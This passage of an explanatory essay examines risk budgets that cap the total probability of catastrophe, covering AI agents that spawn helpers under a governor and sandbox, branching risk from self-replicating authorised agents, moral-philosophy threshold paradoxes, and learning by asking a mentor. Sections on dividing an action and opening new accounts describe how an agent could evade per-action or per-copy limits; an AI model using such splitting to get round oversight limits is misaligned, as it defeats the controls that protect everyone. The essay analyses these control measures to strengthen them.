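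They still trained their robots with the cumulative form, since using the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse. Their humanoid learned to walk with similar rewards and far fewer violations than under standard training, although some assumptions of their theory did not hold in the experiments. Their limit covers only a single episode, so a lifetime budget also has to include the training episodes, unless the learner trains in simulation, as theirs did.

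### Does survival refill the budget?

*Risk Contracts*, a post, proposes treating risks to humanity like carbon emissions. Someone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy the world could do so after buying enough risk allowance from others. In response, people on the discussion forum LessWrong argued about whether a risk should still count against whoever took it once it has passed without harm. Carbon dioxide stays in the air after a power station closes, but a risk that caused no harm leaves nothing behind, so the reason to keep counting it is less obvious.

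Under the post's example rules, an agent starts with a budget of five in a trillion and, for each action it takes, subtracts the probability that the action destroys the world. Before it transfers any of the budget, it deducts for the chance that the recipient will break the rules. An agent that creates another agent must give the new agent a share of its own budget.

In the post's example, each AI system builds a successor and passes on half its risk budget, and each extra unit of safety work halves the risk. The tenth successor needs ten units of work and the hundredth needs 100. The total is 55 units for ten successors and 5,050 for 100, so total work grows roughly with the square of the number of generations.

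A commenter objected that the budget "replenishes". Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small risk of dying, as seen from Thursday. By Saturday the driver knows that it cost nothing, and has a whole future to risk again. The commenter made the point sharper with Russian roulette, played with a six-chamber revolver and a fresh spin before each pull. Subtracting 1/6 for each pull from a budget of 1 allows only six pulls. Yet a player who makes seven pulls still has a 28% chance of survival:

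$$\left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^7 \approx 0.28$$

Subtraction also makes the amount deducted depend on how the player describes the game. The same game uses 7/6 of the budget when described as seven separate events, but 72% when described as one.

The post's author replied that the budget measures the share of possible futures, weighted by probability, that an agent has spoiled, so surviving in one future does not restore the spoiled ones. The author also knew that subtraction takes too much from the budget, but considered the effect negligible for small probabilities.

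Each of them is right about a different question. A survivor who asks only how dangerous the next pull is should ignore the earlier ones, because the risk is 1/6 every time. But a promise of at most a 1% chance of catastrophe over 50 years covers every risk taken in that period, including those that turned out harmless. If each survival reset the total to zero, the operator could take any number of risks without breaking the promise, because anyone able to check the total would have survived.

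The commenter also doubted that a budget was needed, arguing that an agent should take an action if and only if its benefits outweigh its risks. Somebody also has to choose the size of the budget, presumably by weighing costs and benefits. The author answered that this reasoning fails when many agents can't coordinate. If each of 1,000 people independently accepts a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the world for a large personal gain, the chance that one of them destroys it is 63%. This is a strong reason for a shared cap, but it doesn't determine the cap's size. The post's author admits that its figures are arbitrary. Ayton and Williams let the permitted probability of failure rise with a mission's expected reward, but each further gain in reward raises it by less. Somebody still has to decide how much risk a given reward is worth.

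### The consistent update

The product formula shows how much of the budget should remain after survival. Let $\delta$ be the cap on the total probability, $a$ the charge for the first action and $b$ the probability of catastrophe afterwards, given that the first action went well. The cap requires

$$a + (1-a)\,b \le \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b \le \frac{\delta - a}{1-a}$$

After a charge of 0.4%, a budget of 1% becomes

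$$\frac{0.01-0.004}{1-0.004} \approx 0.00602$$

or about 0.602%. Subtraction alone leaves 0.6%. Survival therefore refills the budget by 0.002 percentage points, whereas starting again at 1% would add 0.4. An operator who resets the budget to 1% in each of 100 periods, and uses it all each time, has a total chance of catastrophe of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

People may still decide to accept a further 1% after each period, but this is a new decision to take more risk and does not follow from having survived.

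The update also solves the roulette puzzle. With a budget of 1, the formula gives $(1-a)/(1-a) = 1$ after every pull, so the budget never shrinks, which is correct because a 100% cap sets no limit on risk. With a budget of 60%, subtraction allows three pulls, while the exact update allows five, which together have a 59.8% chance of killing the player. The author's reply holds at small probabilities. If each action has a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, a 1% budget allows 10,000 actions under subtraction and about 10,050 under the exact update.

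Planning researchers use the same relation. In *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, Khonji (2022) uses the term "risk budget" for the cap on the probability that a plan fails at any step. He computes a plan's risk backwards from its last step, as the current risk $r$ plus $(1-r)$ times the future risk. Finding the best plan within the budget is much harder than checking whether a given plan meets it, because the risk allowed in one situation depends on how much risk the plan takes in all the others. Khonji notes that the problem is NP-hard even for two-step plans if the plan must specify a single action for each situation, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

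The exact update has two requirements that someone subtracting fixed charges may miss. First, each charge must bound the risk given that earlier actions went well. After an operator has safely opened 5,000 of the 10,000 valves, the bad one must be among the other 5,000, so the next valve needs a charge of 1 in 5,000. Second, the operator must know that the catastrophe has not already begun. If a laboratory may have released a pathogen that nobody has yet detected, it can't add even the small refill to its budget. *RAO* (Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, 2016) extends the calculation of a plan's risk to agents that cannot fully observe their situation.

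A planner that revises its plan as it goes can accidentally reset its risk budget. Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of completing a mission safely. After a harmless first step, the system is equally likely to be in a good position, from which the old plan is certain to succeed, or a bad one, from which no plan has more than a 98% chance. If the planner resets its budget in the good position and accepts a 1% risk from there, the mission's overall chance of success falls to the average of 99% and 98%, so the total risk rises to 1.5%. This happens even though the planner never knowingly accepted more than a 1% risk when it had a choice.

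Wang and Gros prevent this by comparing each new plan with the old one from the current position. The new plan must be at least as safe as the old one, or fall short by no more than a factor set in advance. The initial safety multiplied by all these factors must still meet the required level. If no shortfall is allowed, the planner in the good position must stay at 100%, and the one in the bad position can continue at 98%. Planners that look only a few steps ahead have a related problem. Ayton and Williams point out that they can stay within the limit over each short stretch without counting the risk that comes later.

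### Charging before an irreversible action

*Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (Wang, September 2026) proposed a risk budget for AI agents that create other agents. For example, a coding agent repairing a live service might create helpers to find the fault and draft patches, and those helpers may create their own. Most of them work on a disposable copy of the code, but eventually one asks permission to install its patch on the live service.

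The method, Progressive Risk Vesting, charges the budget at that point and not when the helper comes into existence. Until then the helper works in a sandbox, where outside controls are meant to make the catastrophe unreachable, so it uses computing power but none of the risk budget. When an agent requests an irreversible action, or access that could make one possible, a separate program called the governor takes these steps:

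1. Refuse the request if it breaks a fixed rule, such as one on permissions.
2. Set a charge that is at least the probability of catastrophe given everything known so far, including the reasons for choosing this request.
3. If the charge exceeds the remaining budget, refuse the request or ask for a narrower one.
4. Otherwise, subtract the charge and authorise one execution.

A refused request uses none of the budget. Once an action has begun, the amount deducted for it is not returned, even if all goes well, and a second attempt requires a new deduction. Agents can pass parts of the budget on to their helpers but can't copy it.

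Let $H_i$ be the event that authorised action $i$ causes the catastrophe, $a_i$ its charge, and $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ everything the governor knows before it authorises the action. Wang's theorem assumes that

$$P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \le a_i \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i a_i \le \delta \quad \text{in every run}$$

The probability that any authorised action causes the catastrophe is then at most $\delta$. The proof for any finite number of actions takes one line:

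$$P\Big(\bigcup_i H_i\Big) \le \sum_i P(H_i) = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1})\big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i a_i\Big] \le \delta$$

The first step is the union bound. The second holds because an event's overall probability is the average of its probabilities under each possible history. The third holds because each of those probabilities is at most the charge for that history, and the last holds because the charges never total more than $\delta$. Because $\delta$ bounds the risk of any finite number of actions, it also bounds the risk of an endless sequence.

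The theorem doesn't require independent risks or a fixed number of actions, and agents may choose each action based on earlier results. It is therefore well suited to exploration, where nobody can list the actions in advance. Setting the charge is difficult, because a charge that is right on average across all requests can be too low for the requests that agents actually select.

The governor subtracts each charge from the budget and does not restore it if no catastrophe occurs. This gives up very little when the budget is small, and it is safer here because authorised agents may run in parallel, so the governor may have to decide on one request before the outcome of another is known.

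Wang simulated the benefit of charging the budget late. In each of 200,000 episodes, an agent compared candidate solutions using noisy scores and put the one that scored highest into action. The budget was 5% and each charge was 1%. If every candidate incurred a charge when the agent created it, the agent could create only five. If only the chosen candidate incurred a charge, the best number to create was 14, and the average result improved by 5.75% after a deduction for the extra computing. The size of the gain depends on the distributions Wang chose, but discarded candidates add no risk of catastrophe under any distribution if the sandbox holds.

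### When authorised agents create more of them

Wang also considers the case without a shared budget, where each authorised agent can produce further authorised agents. In the model, each agent independently has the same probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe and produces a random number of authorised successors, with average $R$. For example, if an agent creates three sandboxed candidates and on average half of them are authorised, $R = 1.5$.

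Let $h$ be the probability that an agent and all its descendants cause no catastrophe. The agent itself must do no harm, and neither must the line of descent from any of its successors. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, this gives

$$h = (1-p)\,e^{R(h-1)}$$

If the equation has several solutions between 0 and 1, the largest is the right one.

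For $R = 1.5$, let $p$ shrink towards zero. The equation becomes $h = e^{1.5(h-1)}$, which has the solutions 1 and about 0.417. It is tempting to pick 1, since almost harmless agents ought to be almost safe. But for any $p$ above zero, however small, the only solution lies near 0.417. The chance of catastrophe therefore never falls below

$$1 - 0.417 \approx 58\%$$

The line of authorised agents dies out with probability 0.417. The first agent has no successors with probability $e^{-1.5}$, or about 22%, and some other lines end after a few generations. The remaining 58% continue forever. In an endless line, the risks add up without limit, so even a tiny independent risk from each agent eventually causes a catastrophe, and making each agent safer only delays it.

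The table gives the chance of catastrophe for different values of $R$. The figures for $R = 1.5$ come from solving the equation above. The figures for 0.6 and 1.4, and the first figure for 1, are Wang's.

| Average number of authorised successors | Risk per agent 0.5% | Risk per agent 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |
| 1.5 | 58.8% | 58.3% |

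If each agent authorises an average of $R$ successors and $R$ is below one, the expected number of authorised agents is $1/(1-R)$. The total risk is then about $p/(1-R)$, where $p$ is the risk from each agent, so halving $p$ roughly halves the total. When $R$ is exactly one, the total risk is about $\sqrt{2p}$, and $p$ must fall to a quarter of its value to halve it. When $R$ is above one, the total risk has a floor that making individual agents safer cannot remove. $R$ counts only successors that receive authority, so an agent can create many sandboxed candidates while $R$ stays below one.

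A shared budget keeps this growth within the cap, whatever the value of $R$. If each agent's authority needs a charge of 0.01%, a budget of 1% covers 100 agents and the governor refuses the next request. A limit on the number of generations also removes the floor, because it stops the tree from growing forever, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk.

The simulation and branching figures are synthetic, and Wang states that they do not estimate the safety of deployed agents, whose failures are unlikely to be independent. If all the agents run on the same model, and there is a 2% chance that the model has a flaw that will cause a catastrophe, the total risk is at least 2%, however few successors there are. If the flaw would strike at the first authorised action, that action alone carries a risk of at least 2%, so a governor with a risk budget of 1% has to refuse it.

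## What counts as one action, and whose actions are totalled

A limit on each action depends on where one action ends and the next begins, and a budget depends on whose actions it covers. Suppose a rule forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of causing some terrible outcome. Two acts with independent chances of 4% each both satisfy it. Together they have a chance of

$$1-(1-0.04)^2 = 0.0784$$

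or 7.84%, which would be too high for a single act. Philosophers disagree about whether a sensible rule can permit each act and forbid the pair.

### Two skiers

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem for moral theories that prohibit some kinds of act however much good they would do. In their example, a marksman sees two skiers going down a mountain by different paths. Each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill a different group of ten people, and the marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. Under his moral theory, he should shoot people who are trying to kill others, but he must never kill someone who endangers others innocently. He can't tell whether the skiers know what they are doing.

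Suppose each skier has an independent 4% chance of being innocent, and the theory sets a threshold of 5%. The objection to the threshold then runs as follows:

1. Shooting the first skier is permissible, whether or not the marksman shoots the second, because the risk is 4%.
2. Shooting the second skier is permissible, whether or not he shoots the first, for the same reason.
3. If each of two acts is permissible whether or not he does the other, then doing both is permissible.
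4. Doing both is impermissible, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is 7.84%.

These four claims can't all be true. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, calls the third "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong" and shows why it needs the words "whether or not". A bomb disposal officer can defuse a bomb by cutting the red wire or the blue one, but cutting both sets it off. Cutting the red wire is permissible only if she leaves the blue one uncut, so her case isn't a counterexample to the principle. The skiers are different because shooting one has no effect on whether the other is innocent.

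The marksman might reject the fourth claim and judge each shot separately. But suppose he could kill both skiers with one bullet. The threshold would forbid that shot, because it is a single act with a 7.84% risk, yet would allow him to kill the same two people with two bullets. The number of bullets hardly seems to matter morally.

### Three ways to treat a risk

Huemer extends the problem to any view on which one consideration outweighs every possible amount of another. A cap on the chance of catastrophe has this form if no benefit can justify exceeding it. He considers three ways to apply such a view when the outcome is uncertain:

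- Zero tolerance forbids any act with some chance of the bad outcome. Almost every act has some chance of almost anything, so this forbids nearly everything. Even an afternoon walk might break a promise that the walker has forgotten.
- Tolerance up to certainty forbids only acts that are sure to cause the bad outcome. Almost nothing is sure, so this forbids nearly nothing.
- A threshold between the two gives reasonable answers for single acts, but permits each of two acts while forbidding the pair.

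Huemer's own solution is to give the bad outcome a very large but finite weight. A 4% chance of it then counts for 4% of that weight, and two such chances count for 8%, whether we treat them as one act or two. The paradox disappears because there is no longer a threshold. But a large enough benefit could then justify any risk of catastrophe, even a certainty, which is what people who want a fixed cap are trying to rule out.

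### Applying the threshold to everything an agent does

The marksman could instead treat the 5% threshold as a risk budget for all his shots together. Once he has shot one skier, shooting the other would be impermissible.

Huemer objects that such a rule would require closing the courts. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 5%, and juries convict only when the chance of innocence is below 1 in 20,000, a thousandth of that threshold. Over a million convictions at that limit, courts would still punish about 50 innocent people, so the chance of punishing at least one is practically 100%.

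He also asks whose convictions the total should include. If it includes every jury's, the standard of proof rises towards certainty as the courts hear more cases. If each juror counts only their own, the standard depends on who sits on the jury. A new juror could convict at 95% certainty, but one who had already convicted somebody at 96% certainty would need about 99%.

This objection is strong for wrongful convictions. Societies try to reduce them but keep courts open knowing that some will happen, so a cap on the chance of even one is the wrong limit. A catastrophe is different because one is already too many. Huemer finds it implausible that one person should have to refrain from an act because somebody else took a risk yesterday. But if both are risking the same catastrophe, a shared cap has to count the first person's risk against what the second may do.

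### Limits owed to each person

In a 2008 reply, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch argue that the marksman owes the constraint to each skier separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains that their threshold limits the risk of wronging any particular person and does not add together risks to different people. Each skier faces a 4% risk of wrongful death, so the marksman may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The courts can also stay open, because any one innocent person has only a small chance of being convicted.

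The reply fits the argument that one person's safety can't make up for another's injury. But the paradox returns when both acts endanger the same person. If two independent acts each have a 4% chance of killing her, both are below the threshold, but together they expose her to a 7.84% risk.

Huemer adds a case in which the person-by-person rule leads to a terrible result. A soldier in a just war can end it in any of three ways, each of which saves far more people than it kills. The rule forbids exposing any innocent person to more than a 10% risk of death.

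| Tactic | Highest risk to any innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being non-combatants | 10% | 50 | permissible |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 | permissible |

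The rule permits the soldier to kill a million people for certain because he chooses the victims at random. A limit on each person's risk can therefore supplement a limit on the catastrophe itself, but can't replace it.

The reply doesn't help when repeated acts risk a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because every act then endangers the same people. Each person's risk of dying in the catastrophe equals the chance that it happens. One act with a 4% chance of causing it exposes everyone to a 4% risk, and a second independent act with the same chance raises everyone's risk to 7.84%. Keeping each person's risk below 5% therefore requires limiting the combined risk of all the acts, as a single risk budget would.

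### Where the threshold might come from

Thresholds also look arbitrary, since there is no obvious reason why 5% is right and 4% or 6% is wrong. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive a threshold from a principle called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach at least one level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only the tails ticket can pay $2.

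Tarsney applies this to a man who may have promised to help a friend paint her house but would rather watch a match. Keeping a promise is the best outcome and breaking one is the worst. If he made no promise, watching the match is better than painting, and both outcomes fall between those two extremes. Let $p$ be the chance that he made the promise.

| Chance of an outcome at least as good as | If he paints | If he watches the match |
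|---|---|---|
| painting without having promised | 100% | $1-p$ |
| the match, with no promise broken | $p$ | $1-p$ |
| keeping a promise | $p$ | 0 |

Painting dominates when $p$ is at least 50%. In a variant where the man's team might lose and spoil his afternoon, the threshold falls to 40%.

Few people would accept a 49% chance of catastrophe, and Tarsney leaves room for stricter principles. The derivation also relies on ranking a kept promise above every ordinary good. Cancelling a dangerous experiment brings no comparable reward if it just leaves things as they were. Cancelling then dominates only if catastrophe is certain, because otherwise the experiment has some chance of a better result. Tarsney notes that uncertainty about everything else at stake can bring the threshold close to zero, but the threshold then depends on how uncertain the agent is.

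For the skiers, Tarsney proposes to assess only single choices, not the pair. Even with one bullet, the marksman makes two choices if he could have shot either skier alone. But if the only shot available would kill both, he makes one choice with a 7.84% risk, which is impermissible under a 5% threshold. Whether he may kill both skiers with one bullet therefore depends on whether he could have killed just one. Tarsney accepts this as a real drawback.

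He defends it with a series of steps, arguing that it is hard to stop at any other point. Suppose an agent may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others. Then it seems that 1,000 agents may each do the same, with different potential victims. It also seems that one agent may take all 1,000 risks, whether on separate occasions, at once by pressing 1,000 buttons, or with a master button that triggers them all. The next step removes the separate buttons and leaves only the master button. Tarsney thinks an absolutist should stop there, because otherwise the steps continue until the agent may kill ten named people to save 10,000. Stopping earlier would mean that one agent may take a risk that a second may not, only because the second has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

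Tarsney can't think of a reasonable way to deny the step from one agent to 1,000. The step is hard to resist when the agents endanger different victims, but it fails if they all risk the same catastrophe. If 1,000 agents each take an independent 1% risk of causing it, the catastrophe is about 99.996% likely, so a permission that is acceptable for one agent isn't acceptable for all of them. A shared risk budget is therefore reasonable in this case, although it is implausible for Tarsney's separate victims.

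### Why no fixed threshold escapes

Lee-Stronach's *Morality, Uncertainty* shows that the paradox doesn't depend on details such as bullets. In his example, a society can secure its future happiness by running a small risk every week that an innocent child will live in torture. Each week's risk is below the threshold, but over time the total exceeds it.

His proof concerns theories that permit some risks of harm, forbid others even when the harm isn't certain, and judge each act by its own risk alone. It also assumes that the moral value of one act doesn't depend on the others. If each weekly act is permissible, so is the policy of doing them all, because the policy consists only of those acts. But enough weekly risks add up to a forbidden one, so the policy is forbidden when it is described as a single act. The theory must therefore either contradict itself or judge the same conduct differently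 depending on how it is described.

Lee-Stronach avoids the problem by comparing the available acts with each other instead of holding each to a fixed threshold. One version ranks avoiding wrongs strictly above doing good, so benefits only break ties. This is consistent, but it means the slightest reduction in the risk of wrongdoing outweighs any benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the approach "implausibly fanatical".

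The other version caps how much benefits can count. Suppose a catastrophe counts as −1,000 and benefits can never count for more than 50. A 4% risk of catastrophe then counts as −40, so a benefit worth 45 can justify it. Two such risks together count as −78.4, which no benefit can justify. Ordinary weighing therefore produces a 5% threshold, and the second act is wrong because of the first.

This works only if the ceiling of 50 covers both acts together. If each act has its own ceiling, both pass when judged separately but fail when judged as one. So the benefits must be totalled across both acts before the ceiling applies, just as the risks must be. The ceiling also makes saving one person count for less when the act saves many others, which Lee-Stronach acknowledges needs a justification. He argues that benefits lose some of their moral value when someone achieves them by doing wrong.

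### One car or 100,000

When thousands of copies of a machine make similar decisions, somebody has to choose whether to judge each decision separately or all of them together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car or a robot nurse makes decisions on behalf of people, but it may be unclear whether it stands in for a user, who faces one decision at a time, or for a developer or regulator, who controls the decisions of every copy.

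The choice matters because people are often averse to risk. Suppose a rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person or to one where it has a 50% chance of saving three. The risky option saves 1.5 people on average, but many people would choose to save one for certain. Thoma considers that reasonable.

Now suppose a developer has to set the rule for 100 independent cases. Always choosing the certain option saves 100 people. Always choosing the risky one saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The caution that seemed reasonable in one case would almost certainly lead to more deaths across all 100.

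In one example, a driver has a 0.3% chance of killing a pedestrian by staying in lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car by changing lanes. Many drivers would stay in lane to avoid any chance of killing two people. But over 100,000 such decisions, always staying in lane would kill about 300 people, while always changing lanes would kill about 200 and have only a 0.7% chance of killing more than 250.

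Thoma concludes that either answer has a serious drawback. If machines stand in for their users, designers should program them to be cautious, even though more people will almost certainly die in total. If they stand in for developers or regulators, designers should program them to choose by average outcomes. Companies and governments then impose one attitude to risk where people reasonably disagree, and users have to accept decisions they would not have made. Saying that everyone shares responsibility doesn't help, because the designer still has to choose one framing of the decision. It may also be unfair to blame users for choices that make sense only across the whole fleet.

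Thoma's case for going by the averages relies on outcomes being independent and evening out over many decisions. No later success makes up for a catastrophe, so when one is possible, adding up the decisions is instead a reason for more caution with each one. Suppose an AI assistant has an independent one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe each time it acts. A user who asks it to act 1,000 times faces a total risk of about one in a million, while a developer with 10 million such users faces an almost certain catastrophe.

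A developer and a cautious user can reasonably disagree about whose actions to total when assessing the risk of road accidents. But if a catastrophe would affect everyone, counting only the user's own actions leaves out most of the risk.

### Dividing an action

An actor can get round a per-event limit by dividing an act into parts. An act with a 50% chance of catastrophe fails a 5% limit, but if it is divided into 14 parts with equal, independent risks, each part passes with a risk of about 4.8%. A system forbidden to install an untested controller across a whole power grid could install it one substation at a time.

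Tarsney's way of counting choices doesn't prevent this. He suggests counting one choice for each thing the agent can control independently. A system that controls each substation separately would then have many choices, each with its own allowance, and so would be allowed more total risk than a system that can only switch the whole grid at once, which would have one choice.

Banking regulators deal with a similar trick. American banks must report cash deposits of more than $10,000, so some customers split large sums into smaller deposits to avoid the report. Splitting deposits this way is a crime. Banks must also add together the cash deposits they know one person made on the same day, so the $10,000 threshold applies to the daily total.

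Dividing an act can also make it safer. An engineer who installs a controller at one substation and watches it for a week may discover a fault before it affects the others. As with Wildavsky's small doses, testing one site first helps little if the first failure can bring down the whole grid.

### Opening a new account

Splitting an act into parts doesn't evade a budget if every part draws on the same account, but opening a new account does. If a trading program may lose $10,000 per session, it can lose $100,000 over ten sessions without exceeding the limit in any of them. If each copy of an AI agent has its own risk budget, the total risk allowed grows with every new copy, just as Huemer's courts could lower the standard of proof by replacing experienced jurors with new ones. If ten firms each allow themselves a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and their risks are independent, the chance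 that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 9.6%.

The remedy is to keep a single total for whoever would suffer the harm, regardless of who causes it. A patient's lifetime limit for doxorubicin works this way, because it includes doses from every hospital. If everyone would suffer the harm, one total has to cover all sessions, copies and firms. Ten firms sharing a 1% budget equally would have 0.1% each, and an eleventh could start only if the others gave up part of their shares.

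A developer can enforce a shared account across its own copies but not on its rivals, and a national regulator cannot enforce one on firms abroad. Someone also has to divide the budget fairly. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only within an "equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". That would rule out a division in which some firms take the profits while everyone else only bears the risk.

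## Whether the risk of an untried action can be known

A risk budget works only if each risk charge is at least as high as the action's true probability of catastrophe. If people have performed an action many times, their record may provide an estimate of this probability. For an untried action, the operator must set the charge without a record, and testing the action could itself cause the catastrophe.

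Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, call the problem hopeless for an agent that can learn only by trying actions, because any untried action might lead to "paradise or disaster". People rarely learn dangerous skills that way. A trainee surgeon, for example, asks an experienced one, and Plaut and colleagues let their agent ask for help too.

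### Survival as a product

In each round of the model, the agent sees a situation and either picks an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what the mentor would do. The payoff of a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of getting through every round without a catastrophe.

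Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's:

$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,m_t)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the payoff in round $t$, $x_t$ is the situation, $m_t$ is the mentor's action and $y_t$ is the agent's.

Most theories of learning require only that the average regret per round shrink to zero, which is too weak when a single mistake can be catastrophic. Suppose a learner makes $\sqrt{T}$ mistakes in $T$ rounds, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. In 10,000 rounds it makes 100 mistakes and has a 37% chance of surviving. In a million rounds it makes 1,000 mistakes, and its chance of surviving drops to about 0.004%, even though its average risk per round has fallen from 0.01% to 0.001%.

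Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the planned number of rounds grows. Risk still accumulates within a single run, but an agent preparing for a longer run has to be more cautious from the start. Its only feedback is the mentor's answers. It never sees payoffs, because in real life people observe whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was.

### Why occasional questions may not be enough

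Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds has a regret that approaches 1. This means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one, even if the agent knows every situation in advance.

The proof treats situations as random points on a line of length 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest in the middle of the section. Knowing the right action in one section doesn't help identify the right action in the next.

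Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions. If the risk of the wrong action rises by one unit per unit of distance from the section's edge, it peaks at 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. At least 9,000 sections never receive a question, so the agent has to guess there and guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the wrong action in roughly 450,000 rounds, and its chance of survival is about

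$$e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}=e^{-11.25}\approx \frac{1}{77{,}000}$$

A per-event limit of 1 in 20,000 would have permitted all of those actions. The example is artificial, because real situations usually have patterns that let an agent apply an answer from one case to another. But without such patterns, no choice of questions will help.

### What makes safe learning possible

The agent can keep its total regret close to zero while asking less and less often if three conditions hold:

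1. The mentor is almost always safe. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent whose mentor has a 5% chance of catastrophe can end up with a similar chance. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid an application for which no safe mentor exists.
2. The mentor's answers carry over to similar situations, which they call local generalisation. If the agent uses an answer from situation $x'$ in situation $x$, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's own choice by at most $L$ times the distance between the two situations, for some fixed number $L$.
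3. The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn.

One measure of simplicity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. Rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than some distance" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single distance, the class contains a rule that brakes and one that doesn't, but no rule brakes at 20 metres and drives on at 10.

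A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are random and not too concentrated in one place. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the proof needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the adversary can force on the best possible learner. The braking rules have an infinite Littlestone dimension, because the adversary can always pick a distance between the longest one where the answer is known to be "brake" and the shortest one where it is known to be "drive on". The learner may therefore never stop making mistakes. In the example with 10,000 sections, any pattern of answers is possible, so the VC dimension grows with the number of sections.

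The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a rule about unfamiliar situations:

1. Give every candidate policy a weight. Ask the mentor in randomly chosen rounds, and lower the weight of each policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. In the other rounds, pick a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
3. If the mentor has shown that action in a sufficiently similar situation, take it. Otherwise, ask.

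The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the rule about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be. If the agent makes 200 mistakes and each adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk, the total extra risk is at most 0.2%.

This agent never estimates the risk of any action and doesn't need to know $L$. This is an advantage for learning but a drawback for a risk budget, because an operator who wants to know whether the total risk stays below 1% does need $L$. Measuring $L$ means finding out how quickly danger can rise between similar situations. The theorem shows that the extra risk approaches zero as runs get longer, but it doesn't provide a risk figure for an individual action that the operator could count against the budget.

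### Actions that change everything afterwards

An agent's actions can affect which situations it faces later, as when a robot drives off a cliff instead of staying on the road. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such cases. Its agent also seeks reward, may be unable to return to an earlier state, and cannot start again.

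Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to "Heaven", where rewards are always high, and the other to "Hell", where they are always low. Some researchers measure regret against the best the agent could do from its current position. By that measure an agent in Hell does perfectly, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place but chooses their own actions. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent doesn't, the agent's regret grows in every later round by the full difference between their rewards.

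They prove that, under conditions like those of the earlier model, both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of rounds. The main step is to show that the agent's shortfall in reward over $T$ rounds is at most $T+1$ times a bound on the total irreversible damage. If that bound approaches zero, so does the average shortfall per round.

The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complex. If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of rounds that include a question shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

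| Numbers describing a situation | Share of a million rounds with a question | Rounds until the share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

These are upper bounds, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the agent examples at the start could improve the bounds considerably. They still consider the algorithm unready for practical use.

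The most demanding assumption is that the agent can measure exactly how far a situation is from the ones it knows. In practice this requires a near-perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. On an X-ray, a spot of 3.1 millimetres usually means much the same as one of 3 millimetres. If the danger jumps at 3 millimetres, an agent whose detector treats the two as similar will not ask for help when it needs it most. The agent must also see everything relevant about its situation, and it cannot learn from near misses the way a person becomes more careful after serious food poisoning.

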